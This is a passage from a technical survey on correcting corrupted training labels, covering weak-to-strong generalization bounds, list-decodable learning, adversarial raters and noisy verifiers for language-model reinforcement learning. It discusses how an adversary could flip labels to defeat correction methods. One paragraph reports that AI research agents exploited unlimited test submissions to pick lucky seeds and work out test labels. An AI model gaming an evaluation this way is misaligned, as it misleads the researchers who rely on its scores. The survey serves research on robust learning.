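As with SubSVMs, relabelling works well on some datasets and achieves nothing on others. For program code, it can't be true both that only 33% of the changes were correct and that the error rate fell from 20% to 19.9%, because with two classes, a method that gets most of its changes wrong increases the number of errors. Without the second model, the error rate for program code rose from 20% to 30.8%.

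On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues also tried uniformly random errors, confusions between similar classes, and a mixture of all three kinds. Between 5% and 12% of the labels were wrong after relabelling.

*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced CANOLA, which changes labels more gradually. CANOLA trains one network on all the data and another on a growing subset judged clean. At first, a label enters this subset if the first network predicts it, but later both networks have to agree. CANOLA then uses the second network's predictions to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each of the others.

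CANOLA uses these rates to continue training the second network on the whole dataset. The network predicts clean labels, and CANOLA uses the error rates to convert these predictions into expected observed labels, which it compares with the observed labels. Once the loss stabilises, CANOLA moves each label part of the way towards the network's prediction and repeats the whole process. On RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs, this gradual approach reduced the errors from 35.9% to 21.2%, while replacing labels outright in each round reduced them to 28.7%.

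For five of the six datasets in these tests, the errors came from automatic labelling by a language model, by classifiers trained on a few correct labels, or, for text, by a combination of simple rules. The sixth, Clothing1M, has naturally occurring errors. CANOLA reduced the number of wrong labels in all 18 combinations of dataset and labelling method, by about a quarter on average. The best result was on AG News with rule-based labels, where the error rate fell from 44.1% to 16.4%. On Clothing1M it fell from 38.3% to 28.5%, and on a set of Yahoo questions from 78.3% to 68.0%.

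Fewer wrong labels did not always produce a better classifier. In one test on OrganAMNIST, a set of medical images, CANOLA reduced the label error rate from 27.6% to 21.5%, but the score of a classifier trained on the corrected labels fell from 80 to 75 out of 100. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it matters which labels a method corrects, as well as how many.

The two systems had to correct different errors, so their results are not directly comparable. Both did better in most tests than Docta, Zhu and colleagues' software, which relabels examples according to their neighbours. On AG News articles labelled by a language model, Docta increased the error rate from 19% to 22%, while CANOLA reduced it to 16%.

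Neither system was tested against an adversary. A language model's errors are probably harder to correct than random flips, since a model may make the same mistake on many similar examples, but nobody chose these errors to defeat the method. An adversary could flip all the labels in a group of similar emails. RELABELER would accept these labels in its first step because they match their neighbours, and it never changes a label it has accepted.

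## Correcting a weak labeller's errors from neighbouring examples

When a language model or a simple rule labels a dataset, it makes systematic errors, repeating the same mistake on many examples of the same kind. A model trained on these labels can still be more accurate than the labeller. Researchers call the labeller the teacher and the trained model the student. When the student is the more capable model, they call the effect weak-to-strong generalization. If the student is also more accurate on the training examples, its predictions can replace the teacher's labels.

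### Experiments with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model as the teacher, in place of people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between the teacher and this comparison model that the student closes. If the teacher is right on 60% of examples, the student on 75% and the comparison model on 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

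On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. An extra loss term that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The models did much worse at predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, the kind of label HH-RLHF contains.

Preference data was still difficult in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of only 0.23. Nine AI agents that invented and tested their own methods then reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. That score may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and sometimes exploited this to select lucky random seeds or work out test labels. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming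 data with only its settings adjusted. Another of their methods raised a production-scale model's score by half a point, which is within the noise.

### Neighbours and expansion

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct its teacher's errors. In the theory, the teacher's label can be any function of the example, so the errors don't have to follow a noise model. This includes labels flipped by an adversary, as long as identical examples have identical labels.

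In the theory, each example has a neighbourhood, such as all paraphrases of a text, or all images within some distance of an image in a network's internal representation. A student is robust at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbours the same label.

If a robust student copies 40 of the teacher's wrong labels, it gives the same wrong answers to all the neighbours of these examples, including any that the teacher labelled correctly. Copying the mistakes avoids 40 disagreements with the training labels, but if the 40 examples have 60 correctly labelled neighbours, it creates 60 disagreements there. A student trained to match the teacher as closely as possible therefore does better by correcting these mistakes than by copying them.

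Expansion extends this idea to whole sets of examples. A set B expands to a set A with factor c if every subset containing more than a share q of B has neighbours that make up more than c times as large a share of A. With c = 0.8, for example, the neighbours of any half of B make up more than 40% of A. The condition only has to hold for subsets that a possible student could produce, such as the examples in B that it gets right. (Self-expansion, despite the similar name, measures how well one part of a dataset predicts the rest.)

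In the example with 40 copied mistakes, the wrongly labelled examples expand to the correctly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues' main bound uses expansion in the opposite direction. If a robust student is right about most of the correctly labelled examples, and these have many wrongly labelled neighbours, it must be right about those neighbours too. In a simple case, clusterable data where all the examples in a cluster are neighbours and every cluster has the same share of wrong labels, c is close to 1.

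Earlier theorems of this kind required the student to give most examples the same label as all their neighbours. Lang and colleagues need only average-case robustness, meaning that the student gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. They call a student η-robust at an example if at most a share η of the neighbours get a different label from the example. If an example and a random neighbour get different labels 1% of the time on average, then by Markov's inequality the student is 0.2-robust on at least 95% of the examples. In return, they need a stronger form of expansion, in which neighbourhoods remain large even if one ignores the links to some neighbours, up to a share η of the total weight of the links.

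### The error bound

The bound applies to each true class separately. Let νᵢ be the corruption fraction within class i, which must be below one half. Let d be the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels, and u the share on which the student is not robust. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The correctly labelled examples of the class expand to the wrongly labelled ones with factor c, for some q below ¾(1 − 2νᵢ).
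- The student disagrees with the teacher or fails to be robust on at most a share (1 − νᵢ + 3cνᵢ)/4 of the class.

Then

student's error ≤ d + νᵢ(1 − 3c/2) + 2νᵢu/(1 − 2νᵢ).

The argument is simplest for a student that is robust everywhere, so that u = 0:

1. By the triangle inequality, the student's error is at most d + νᵢ.
2. This sum counts each label that the student corrects twice, once as a disagreement and once as a wrong label, even though the student is right about it. If the student corrects a share κ of the wrong labels, its error is therefore at most d + νᵢ − 2κνᵢ.
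3. The student is right about at least three quarters of the correctly labelled examples, since otherwise it would disagree with the teacher more often than the second condition allows.
4. By expansion, the neighbours of these examples include at least a share 3c/4 of the wrongly labelled ones. The student is right about these too, so κ is at least 3c/4, which gives the bound.

Suppose that a class consists of 1,000 spam emails, that the teacher labels 200 of them "ok", and that c = 0.8. A robust student that disagrees with the teacher on 180 emails has an error of at most

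0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 14%,

compared with the teacher's 20%. In general, the guarantee for a robust student is better than the teacher's error if d is below 1.5cνᵢ, which is 24% here. With the same disagreement but c = 0.6, the guarantee is 20%, which is no improvement, and with c = 0.4 it is 26%. Imperfect robustness also weakens the guarantee. At c = 0.8, every percentage point of u adds two thirds of a point, so the advantage over the teacher disappears when the student is not robust on 9% of the emails.

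Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which limits the student's error rate to 7% instead of 14% in this example. In the worst case, the student mislabels 25 of the 800 emails the teacher labelled correctly and corrects 155 of the teacher's 200 errors. It then disagrees with the teacher on 180 emails and is wrong on 70.

A robust student can't match the teacher's labels much better than this. Even if it makes no mistakes on the correctly labelled emails, it must correct at least 160 of the wrong labels because of expansion, so d is at least 16%. A student that fits the labels more closely must give different labels to neighbouring emails.

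### Measuring expansion on movie reviews

Testing whether real data expands requires knowing which examples are neighbours. Two reviews in a dataset are rarely paraphrases of each other, so for each wrongly labelled review in a sample, Lang and colleagues generate a correctly labelled paraphrase to serve as its neighbour. To estimate c for a set of reviews that a student classifies correctly, they divide the share of the paraphrases that fall in the set by the share of ordinary correctly labelled reviews that do.

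They prove that, with enough examples, the estimates are unlikely to be much too high for any of the sets that the possible students produce. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of these sets. Finding the set with the smallest c is intractable, so they trained the student five times on random subsets of the data and used the smallest value they found. Some other set may have a smaller c. However, creating only one paraphrase per review can miss neighbours and make c look too small.

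The experiment used movie reviews from IMDb. The teacher was a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contains "horrible" more often. It leaves the other 94% of reviews unlabelled. The student was a linear classifier using features from SentenceBERT, a network that turns text into lists of numbers. To create neighbours, a language model paraphrased each review without either word, and GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the opposite word from the original. For example, a review that calls a film an incredible burden might become one that calls it a horrible burden.

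| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the rule (νᵢ) | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Tighter bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted that the student would correct the rule's labels on negative reviews. It did not predict an improvement on positive reviews, where the worst student was slightly less accurate than the rule. Lang and colleagues left out the term for imperfect robustness when they calculated these bounds. Including it would change the conclusion for negative reviews only if the student failed to be robust on about a quarter of them.

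The argument about copied mistakes explains the difference between the classes. In the worst sets that Lang and colleagues found, copying 100 wrong labels would cause about 138 disagreements on correctly labelled negative reviews, but only about 65 on positive ones. Copying the rule's mistakes can therefore improve the student's fit to its training labels for positive reviews.

On average over the five runs, the student correctly labelled 95.5% of the negative test reviews the rule covers, compared with 89.5% for the rule. For positive reviews the figures were 69.1% and 67.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. If the student relabelled all the reviews the rule covers, the share of wrong labels would fall from roughly 18% to 13%. A learner can't relabel only the class where relabelling works best, because that would require knowing the true classes.

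The student was also right on 81.8% of all test reviews, even though most of them contain neither word and are therefore unlabelled. The same kind of classifier trained on correct labels reached 89.4%. Lang and colleagues prove a second theorem for unlabelled examples, which requires these examples to expand to both correctly and wrongly labelled ones. The theorem bounded the student's error on unlabelled reviews at 37% for the negative class and 33% for the positive class, and the actual errors were at most 16% and 29%.

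A different student, a linear classifier that uses only the counts of each word, did not learn the task from the same labels. It could copy the rule exactly by using only "incredible" and "horrible". It reproduced all of the rule's mistakes and was right on about 50% of all test reviews. When trained on correct labels, it reached 84.9%, so it was capable of learning the task.

There is also some evidence of correction outside text. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline cell nuclei in brain images, on outlines from a general-purpose model that handles overlapping nuclei badly. They report that the network corrected some of its teacher's mistakes and outperformed five widely used methods. But they also filtered out faulty outlines and added artificial examples of overlapping nuclei, so not all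 of the improvement came from learning on weak labels.

### Wrong labels that fill a neighbourhood

The rule's mistakes are relatively easy to correct because they depend on a single word that a paraphrase can replace. An adversary can choose mistakes that remain after paraphrasing. Suppose the 200 wrong labels in the class of 1,000 spam emails belong to a group of advertisements that have no neighbours outside the group. The correctly labelled emails then have no wrongly labelled neighbours, so c is zero. A robust student can agree with the teacher on every email, including the 200 mistakes, which gives it an error of 20%.

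If only half of the wrong labels form such a group and the rest are scattered, c is at most 0.5. A student can then correct the scattered labels and copy the grouped ones, which leaves it wrong on 10% of the emails. The learner can't use the student's fit to the labels to tell how much corruption remains, because the fit is perfect in the worst case.

An adversary can also violate the requirement that νᵢ be below one half for every class by concentrating flips in a small class. In the SubSVMs experiments, when every flip relabelled a member of the smaller class, 75% of that class had wrong labels. The theorem would not apply to that class even on w1a, where only about 2% of all labels were wrong.

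Mistakes can also fill neighbourhoods without an adversary. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) finds that when language models label the nodes of a graph, their labels for the same class can be reliable in one region and unreliable in another. A network that extends these labels to more nodes and then trains on its own predictions can reinforce the mistakes. Correcting the labels with a single table of error rates for the whole graph lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on average, probably because the table's rates were too low for the worst regions.

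Some methods use neighbouring examples to select reliable labels before training. Wen and colleagues' agents invented one that keeps half of the examples, preferring those whose labels match the labels of similar examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences. An adversary can defeat this check, like the first step of RELABELER, by flipping all the labels in a neighbourhood.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, looked for agreement among several teachers instead. They trained a model to judge individual steps of biological reasoning, and measured how much the teachers agreed on each step and on the 20 most similar steps. They also extended Lang and colleagues' bound by replacing its split into right and wrong labels with a probability that each label is right. The extension assumes these probabilities are accurate. If all the teachers make the same mistake throughout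 a neighbourhood, their agreement makes the wrong labels look reliable.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses Lang and colleagues' bound to argue for discarding labels the teacher is unsure about, since this lowers the error rate of the remaining labels. But a stricter threshold also leaves more examples without labels and makes the labelled ones less representative, which can violate the expansion assumption that the bound relies on.

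### Which errors a student inherits

Most theory from 2025 and 2026 replaces neighbourhoods with simpler models of learning, but it also concludes that the student's advantage depends on its inability to copy the teacher. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse students that predict numbers by choosing, from a limited set of functions, the one closest to the teacher. Such a student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent and none of the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The word-counting student is an extreme case, since it could represent every mistake the rule made.

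This could become a problem with more capable students. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may have learned a lot about human behaviour, which would make it easier for them to imitate human supervisors' mistakes.

More training data doesn't always help. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which the student and the teacher use the same method. They prove that the student is more accurate than the teacher only if the number of examples with the teacher's labels lies in an intermediate range. With too few examples, the student learns too little, and with too many, it learns the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that the student should not train for too long, which fits the results on early stopping.

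*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that for a simple target function, the student's error can be on the order of the square of the teacher's. An error of 1% would then shrink to the order of 0.01%. This matches a limit that Medvedev and others proved in 2025. The result is for two-layer networks whose first layer is random, and other target functions or stopping times can produce a smaller improvement or none.

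Results like these are weak evidence about adversarial corruption, because the teachers' errors arise in a way that makes them easier to correct. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that a student can always improve on its teacher's rate of learning if most of the teacher's error comes from the randomness of its training data, but an adversary's label flips don't have to look like random variation.

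Two results are less encouraging even without an adversary. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that in its model, a student trained on weak labels does not converge to the right answer, however much data it gets. This is compatible with Lang and colleagues' theorem, which allows the student to improve on the teacher but does not guarantee that its remaining errors disappear. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) consider data in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with one class, except in a minority of examples. With enough labels from the teacher, the student always improves on the teacher if this minority makes up the same share of both models' training data. If the shares differ, the improvement shrinks and may vanish.

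A learner who has only the teacher's labels often can't tell whether the student has improved on them. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same examples, teacher predictions and student predictions, but different right answers. The teacher's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25 in the first situation, compared with 11.25 and 8.25 in the second. Without any correct answers, no procedure for choosing between the teacher and the student can be right more than half the time in both situations. Expansion is also hard to measure without correct answers. Lang and colleagues could measure it on the movie reviews only because they already knew which of the rule's labels were wrong.

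## When most labels are wrong: candidate lists and trusted labels

Suppose a company sorts its email into "work", "personal" and "advertising", and an adversary changes two thirds of the labels. Two other labellings group the emails the same way as the clean one but swap the names. One calls work emails "personal", personal emails "advertising" and advertisements "work". The other calls work emails "advertising", personal emails "work" and advertisements "personal". The three labellings disagree on every email, and the adversary can make a random third of the observed labels match each of them, so nothing in the observed dataset shows which one is clean. Choosing the labelling that is easiest to learn doesn't help, because the three differ only in the names of the classes and are equally easy to learn.

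The learner can still narrow the possibilities down to three. A list-decodable learning method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is good. With enough classes, the list may need 1/(1 − ν) entries, which is three at ν = 2/3 and ten at ν = 0.9. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) credit list-decodable learning to Balcan and others and add a second model, semi-verified learning, in which the learner also has a few trusted examples. In the email example, one trusted label is enough to choose from the list.

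With two classes, corruption is most harmful when half the labels are wrong. If 90% are wrong, reversing all of them leaves only 10% wrong. A learner can therefore apply a method for small corruption fractions to both the observed labels and their opposites, then use a trusted label or two to choose between the results.

### Drawing samples until one is clean

The most direct way to make a list is to train a classifier on a random sample of r examples, and repeat this until at least one sample is almost certain to be clean. As in the argument about clean samples for SubSVMs, a sample has no wrong labels with probability (1 − ν)^r. A vote needs most samples to be clean, but a list needs only one. For a 99% chance of at least one clean sample, the learner has to draw

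ln(0.01) / ln(1 − (1 − ν)^r)

samples. With ν = 0.6 and r = 5, a sample is clean with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so roughly 450 draws are enough. If 5% of clean samples are unrepresentative and yield a poor classifier, the number rises to about 470. The cost explodes as ν and r grow:

| Sample size r | Draws at ν = 0.6 | Draws at ν = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 | 460,000 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 46 billion |
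| 20 | 420 million | 5 × 10²⁰ |

In the SubSVMs experiments, training 1,000 SVMs took about five seconds. At that speed, 46 billion would take seven years.

Computer vision has used this kind of sampling for decades. *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) introduced RANSAC to fit models to data with many gross errors, such as the output of unreliable feature detectors in images. RANSAC fits a model to a few random data points, counts how many other points fit it, and accepts the model if the count is high enough. *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm* (Fisher, 2002) derives the number of draws from the acceptable probability of failure, as in the formula above. If an image contains several structures, Fisher recommends removing the points that fit the first and starting again, which also produces a list of models.

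The count identifies the right model when the errors are scattered, because scattered errors don't fit any model well. It can mislead when the corrupted examples follow a rule of their own. In the email example, all three labellings agree with exactly a third of the observed labels.

### What the untrusted labels add

If r clean examples are enough to train a good classifier, a learner with r trusted labels can train on those. Choosing a classifier from the list takes about as many trusted labels, and often more. Suppose one of the 450 classifiers is perfect and the learner wants to reject every classifier that is wrong on at least 10% of the data. Such a classifier gets all t random trusted labels right with probability at most 0.9^t. By this calculation, the learner needs about 102 trusted labels to keep the chance that any bad classifier survives below 1%. Even if every bad classifier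 were wrong half the time, the learner would need 16, while five would have been enough for training.

Larger samples don't change this comparison. The number of trusted labels needed to choose from a list grows with the logarithm of its length. The list has on the order of (1/(1 − ν))^r entries, so the logarithm is proportional to r.

With two classes and a corrupted majority, the observed labels are less accurate than random guesses. A learner can instead take a random sample of five examples, ignore their labels and train a classifier on each of the 32 possible labellings. One of these labellings is clean, whatever the adversary did. For r = 10, this produces 1,024 classifiers instead of 46 billion. Repeating the process with a second sample guards against the first being unrepresentative. With K classes, the observed labels are more accurate than random guesses only if more than one in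 K is right, so with ten classes they are still useful at ν = 0.6.

The list is useful when the untrusted data can shorten it. A classifier with error θ agrees with at least a fraction 1 − ν − θ of the observed labels. With ten balanced classes, ν = 0.6 and wrong labels scattered at random, the right classifier agrees with about 40% of the labels and an unrelated one with about 10%, so the learner can discard nearly the whole list without any trusted labels. A list can also help someone who has no trusted labels but knows something else about the data, such as roughly how much of the email is advertising.

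### Short lists for high-dimensional data

Charikar and colleagues prove that the list can stay short even when learning from scratch would take thousands of trusted examples. In their model, a share 1 − ν of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything, including examples an adversary invented. They assume only that the clean data doesn't vary too much in any one direction.

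They explain the short list with a simple argument about averages. Suppose ν = 0.6, and call a set of examples stable if it contains at least 40% of the dataset and its average barely changes when it is cut down to any subset containing at least 8% of the dataset. Suppose also that the clean examples are stable. The learner collects stable sets, no two of which share more than 8% of the dataset, until it can't add another. It can collect at most five. If the clean set is not among them, it must share more than 8% of the dataset with one of them, or the learner could have added it. Because both sets are stable, their averages are close to the average of the examples they share, and so to each other. At least one collected set therefore has an average close to that of the clean examples.

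This is a stricter version of regularity, which concerns random samples. Stability has to hold for every large part of the clean data, including one chosen by an adversary. It is also hard to check, since a search through all subsets takes exponential time. Charikar and colleagues replace the search with an efficient algorithm:

1. Give every data point its own estimate of the answer. Choose these estimates to fit their own points well while keeping them all inside a small ellipse.
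2. For each point, check whether an average of many other points' estimates fits it nearly as well as its own. Reduce the weight of points for which this fails.
3. Repeat until the ellipse is small enough. By then, the clean points still have at least half of their original weight.
4. To get a list, group the estimates into clusters and run the algorithm again on each cluster.

Corrupted points that resemble the clean ones can't move the answer far. Those different enough to move it far resemble few clean points, so the algorithm either gives them less weight or puts them in their own cluster.

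For estimating an average, the result is a list of on the order of 1/(1 − ν) candidates, one of which is within about

σ · √(log(2/(1 − ν)) / (1 − ν))

of the true average, apart from a constant factor. Here σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the clean data in any direction. At ν = 0.9, this distance is about 5.5σ. In 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of σ in each, a single clean example is typically 100σ from the average, so matching the list's accuracy with trusted examples alone would take more than 300 of them. Choosing from the list takes far fewer. Along the line between two candidates, a trusted example typically strays from the true average by only about σ, so one example can distinguish candidates that are many σ apart.

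The theorem is much less useful for classification. Charikar and colleagues apply it to linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss and call the resulting bound "essentially vacuous". The bound is on the order of 1/√(1 − ν), which is at least 1 before multiplying by the constant factor, while a classifier that gives both classes equal probability on every example has a loss of only 0.69. A strong general result was unlikely, since finding a good linear separator can be intractable even when few labels are wrong.

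The result for averages does apply to some classification problems. If two classes form clouds on opposite sides of the origin, multiplying each example by its label, +1 or −1, moves all the correctly labelled examples into one cloud. The centre of this cloud determines a good separator. The wrongly labelled examples form a cloud on the other side, and one trusted label can show which cloud is correctly labelled. But if the two classes are far apart, a learner could find their clouds without looking at the labels.

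*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* asks whether a longer list can contain a more accurate answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that it can if the clean data is Gaussian with the same known standard deviation in every direction. Some candidate is then within ε standard deviations of the true average if the list has on the order of

exp(C · log²(1/(1 − ν)) / ε²)

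entries, for some constant C. With C = 1 and ν = 0.9, this is about 200 candidates for ε = 1 and 1.6 billion for ε = 0.5. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A few dozen trusted examples should be enough to choose among 200 candidates, whereas in 10,000 dimensions, reaching the same accuracy by averaging trusted examples would take about 10,000. However, the algorithm's running time grows at least exponentially with the length of the list, so the result is mainly theoretical.

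Charikar and colleagues proved that a much longer list may not help if the learner knows that the clean data is Gaussian but has only an upper limit on its variance in each direction, rather than the exact standard deviation. At ν = 0.9 in 10,000 dimensions, even with 2⁹⁹⁹⁹ candidates, the probability that all of them are more than 0.3 standard deviations from the true average can be at least one half.

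### Raters of whom few are reliable

Labels often come from many raters, and a learner who knows which labels came from the same rater has more to work with. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study raters who each answer yes/no questions about r randomly chosen items. Reliable raters get each answer wrong independently with probability p, and the others may conspire. The learner also has the true answers for a random set of items. Meister and Valiant prove that the learner can recover nearly all the answers if the reliable share of raters is above

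1/(2 − 2p)^r.

For raters who answer ten questions each, this is 1 in 1,024 if they make no mistakes and about 1 in 360 if they make mistakes 10% of the time.

No method can do better. Suppose each rater judges two items, the right answer to both is "yes", and a quarter of the raters are reliable. The other raters can split equally among the other three combinations of answers. All four combinations are then equally common, so the ratings can't be used to tell which one is right.

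If slightly more than a quarter are reliable, the right combination is slightly more common than a quarter. At least one of the other three must be rarer than that, so the learner can rule it out. The algorithm for r = 2 uses these exclusions as follows:

1. For every pair of items, rule out the rarest combination of answers. If this is "yes" for A and "no" for B, for example, then a "yes" for A implies a "yes" for B.
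2. For each item, find the answer that would imply the answers to at least half of the other items. One of its two possible answers always does this.
3. Assume that every item has the opposite answer, and check this on a random set of trusted answers.
4. If all the checks succeed, nearly all the assumed answers are right. If one fails, the item in question has the answer that determines at least half of the others. Fill those in and repeat with the rest.

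For larger r, the algorithm first turns exclusions for groups of r items into provisional exclusions for smaller groups.

The number of trusted answers needed doesn't depend on the number of items, but it can still be large. The fast algorithm needs on the order of 4^r/ε trusted answers to label all but a fraction ε of the items correctly, which for r = 10 is about a million divided by ε. A much slower method needs only on the order of (r/ε) · log(1/ε). Both need enough raters to cover every possible group of r items several times. With 1,000 items, that takes on the order of a million raters for r = 2 and 10³⁰ for r = 10. Exact recovery can be impossible without trusted answers for nearly all the items, because the exclusions may contain no information about a few unusual items.

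A learner who can ask many workers about the same example needs far fewer trusted labels. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) allows most workers to be adversarial and the reliable ones to make occasional mistakes. Suppose 80% are adversarial and the other 20% are each right at least 99% of the time. On any email, at most about 80.2% of the workers can be expected to be wrong, so if more than 80.2% agree, they are right. If fewer agree, the learner asks a trusted expert and dismisses every worker who was wrong. This removes at least about 19.8% of the workers, and very few of those removed are reliable.

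The number of trusted answers this requires depends on the share of reliable workers but not on the size of the dataset. The number of ordinary labels is a constant multiple of what the learner would need if all labels were correct. However, the theorem requires the reliable workers' error rate to be below one sixteenth of their share of the workforce, which is 1.25% when 80% of workers are adversarial. Zeng and Shen also show that a learner can replace most of the labels with comparisons, in which workers say which of two examples is more likely to be positive.

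A majority can be wrong without being malicious. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is actually Harrisburg. A majority vote would get this wrong however many people answered.

A learner can also try to use adversarial experts' judgements instead of discarding them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) introduces TriTrust-PBRL, which learns a reward function from several experts' preferences between pairs of behaviours, along with a trust value for each expert. This value can be positive, close to zero or negative. A negative value reverses the expert's judgements, so someone who always prefers the worse behaviour becomes a useful source. In four simulated control tasks with adversarial or noisy experts, the method learned good behaviour where giving all experts equal weight failed.

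Reversing the reward function and every trust value together leaves the predictions about the experts' choices unchanged, so the learner can't tell from the preferences alone which version is right. It needs either some trusted comparisons or an assumption that the reliable experts outweigh the others.

### Estimating the error rates from trusted labels

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, tested experimentally how much a small trusted set helps when most other labels may be wrong. Their method, Gold Loss Correction (GLC), uses the trusted labels mainly to estimate a transition matrix:

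1. Train a network to predict the observed labels of the untrusted examples.
2. Apply this network to the trusted examples of each class and average the probabilities it gives to each label. If it predicts the label "dog" with an average probability of 70% for trusted pictures of cats, the estimate is that 70% of cats carry the label "dog".
3. Train a second network to predict true labels. For untrusted examples, use the matrix to convert its predictions into expected observed labels, as CANOLA does. For trusted examples, compare the predictions with the labels directly.

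Labels can be useful even if most of them are wrong. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", all the labels are wrong, but they contain as much information as correct ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on image and text datasets at 11 corruption strengths from 0 to 100%. Some labels changed to a random class, and others to one particular wrong class. The table gives the error rate on new examples, averaged over all strengths, when 5% of the training labels were trusted. "Forward" is an earlier method that estimates the matrix without trusted labels.

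| Dataset and corruption | Trusted labels only | All labels, no correction | Forward | GLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random class | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one wrong class | 39.6% | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, random class | 82.4% | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100, one wrong class | 82.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% |
| IMDb reviews, one wrong class | 36.9% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
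| Parts of speech in tweets, one wrong class | 35.9% | 56.2% | 61.6% | 15.8% |

GLC made far fewer errors than a network trained only on the trusted labels, so the untrusted labels clearly helped. The trusted labels helped most when each class had its own typical wrong label, because a wrong label can then be more common than the right one. When labels changed to random classes on CIFAR-10, Forward did almost as well as GLC while using no trusted labels.

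Another test used labels from a weak classifier, which were wrong for 60% of the CIFAR-10 images and 93% of the CIFAR-100 images. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels trusted, GLC had an error rate of 26.9%. Training on all the labels without correction gave 28.3%, so most of the improvement over the weak classifier came from ordinary training. With 25% of the CIFAR-100 labels trusted, GLC had an error rate of 40.8%, compared with 52.2% for training on the trusted labels alone.

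GLC estimates one set of error rates for each class, so an adversary can defeat it by concentrating the flips in one part of a class. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 emails in a dataset are spam, and the adversary labels all 500 spam newsletters "ok". GLC would estimate that 25% of all spam is labelled "ok". It would then learn to classify the newsletters as good email, because that explains their labels best. With 5% of the labels trusted, only about 25 newsletters have a trusted label, and the other 475 have a wrong one. A classifier trained only on the trusted labels might have classified the newsletters correctly.

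*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) lets the estimated errors vary within a class. Like RELABELER, the method creates pairs of right and simulated wrong labels, but it takes the right ones from the trusted set. A small second network learns from these pairs to correct labels, using the main classifier's internal features. The method averages each correction with earlier ones, using held-out trusted labels to choose the weights, then continues training on the result.

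With 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images and a noise level of 60% on the rest, the final network classified 85% to 93% of new images correctly, depending on the type of noise. Ordinary training finished at 40% to 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues' network classified about 69% correctly after training on 5,000 trusted images alone. On CIFAR-100 with 60% random errors, reducing the trusted set from 5,000 images to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 51% to 44%. Without the averaging, it fell to 22%.

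Progress on naturally occurring errors has been slower. Lin and colleagues report 80.2% accuracy on Clothing1M, but Hendrycks and colleagues had already reached 80.7% in 2018. The two groups used different networks, and Hendrycks and colleagues also trained theirs directly on the trusted images.

### Wrong rewards for language models

Wrong labels can also affect language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the approved answers more likely. The program may be unreliable, or the reference answer it uses may be wrong.

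*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a checker's errors mainly slow training if it approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it approves wrong answers at a higher rate, the model gets worse until wrong answers dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with simulated errors showed the predicted change at the point where the two rates are equal.

Under this rule, a model can improve even if most of the checker's verdicts are wrong. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are wrong, and the checker approves 60% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. Then 55% of its verdicts are wrong, but a right answer is still more likely to be approved than a wrong one. In label recovery, by contrast, the adversary could choose the problems on which the checker is more likely to approve a wrong answer.

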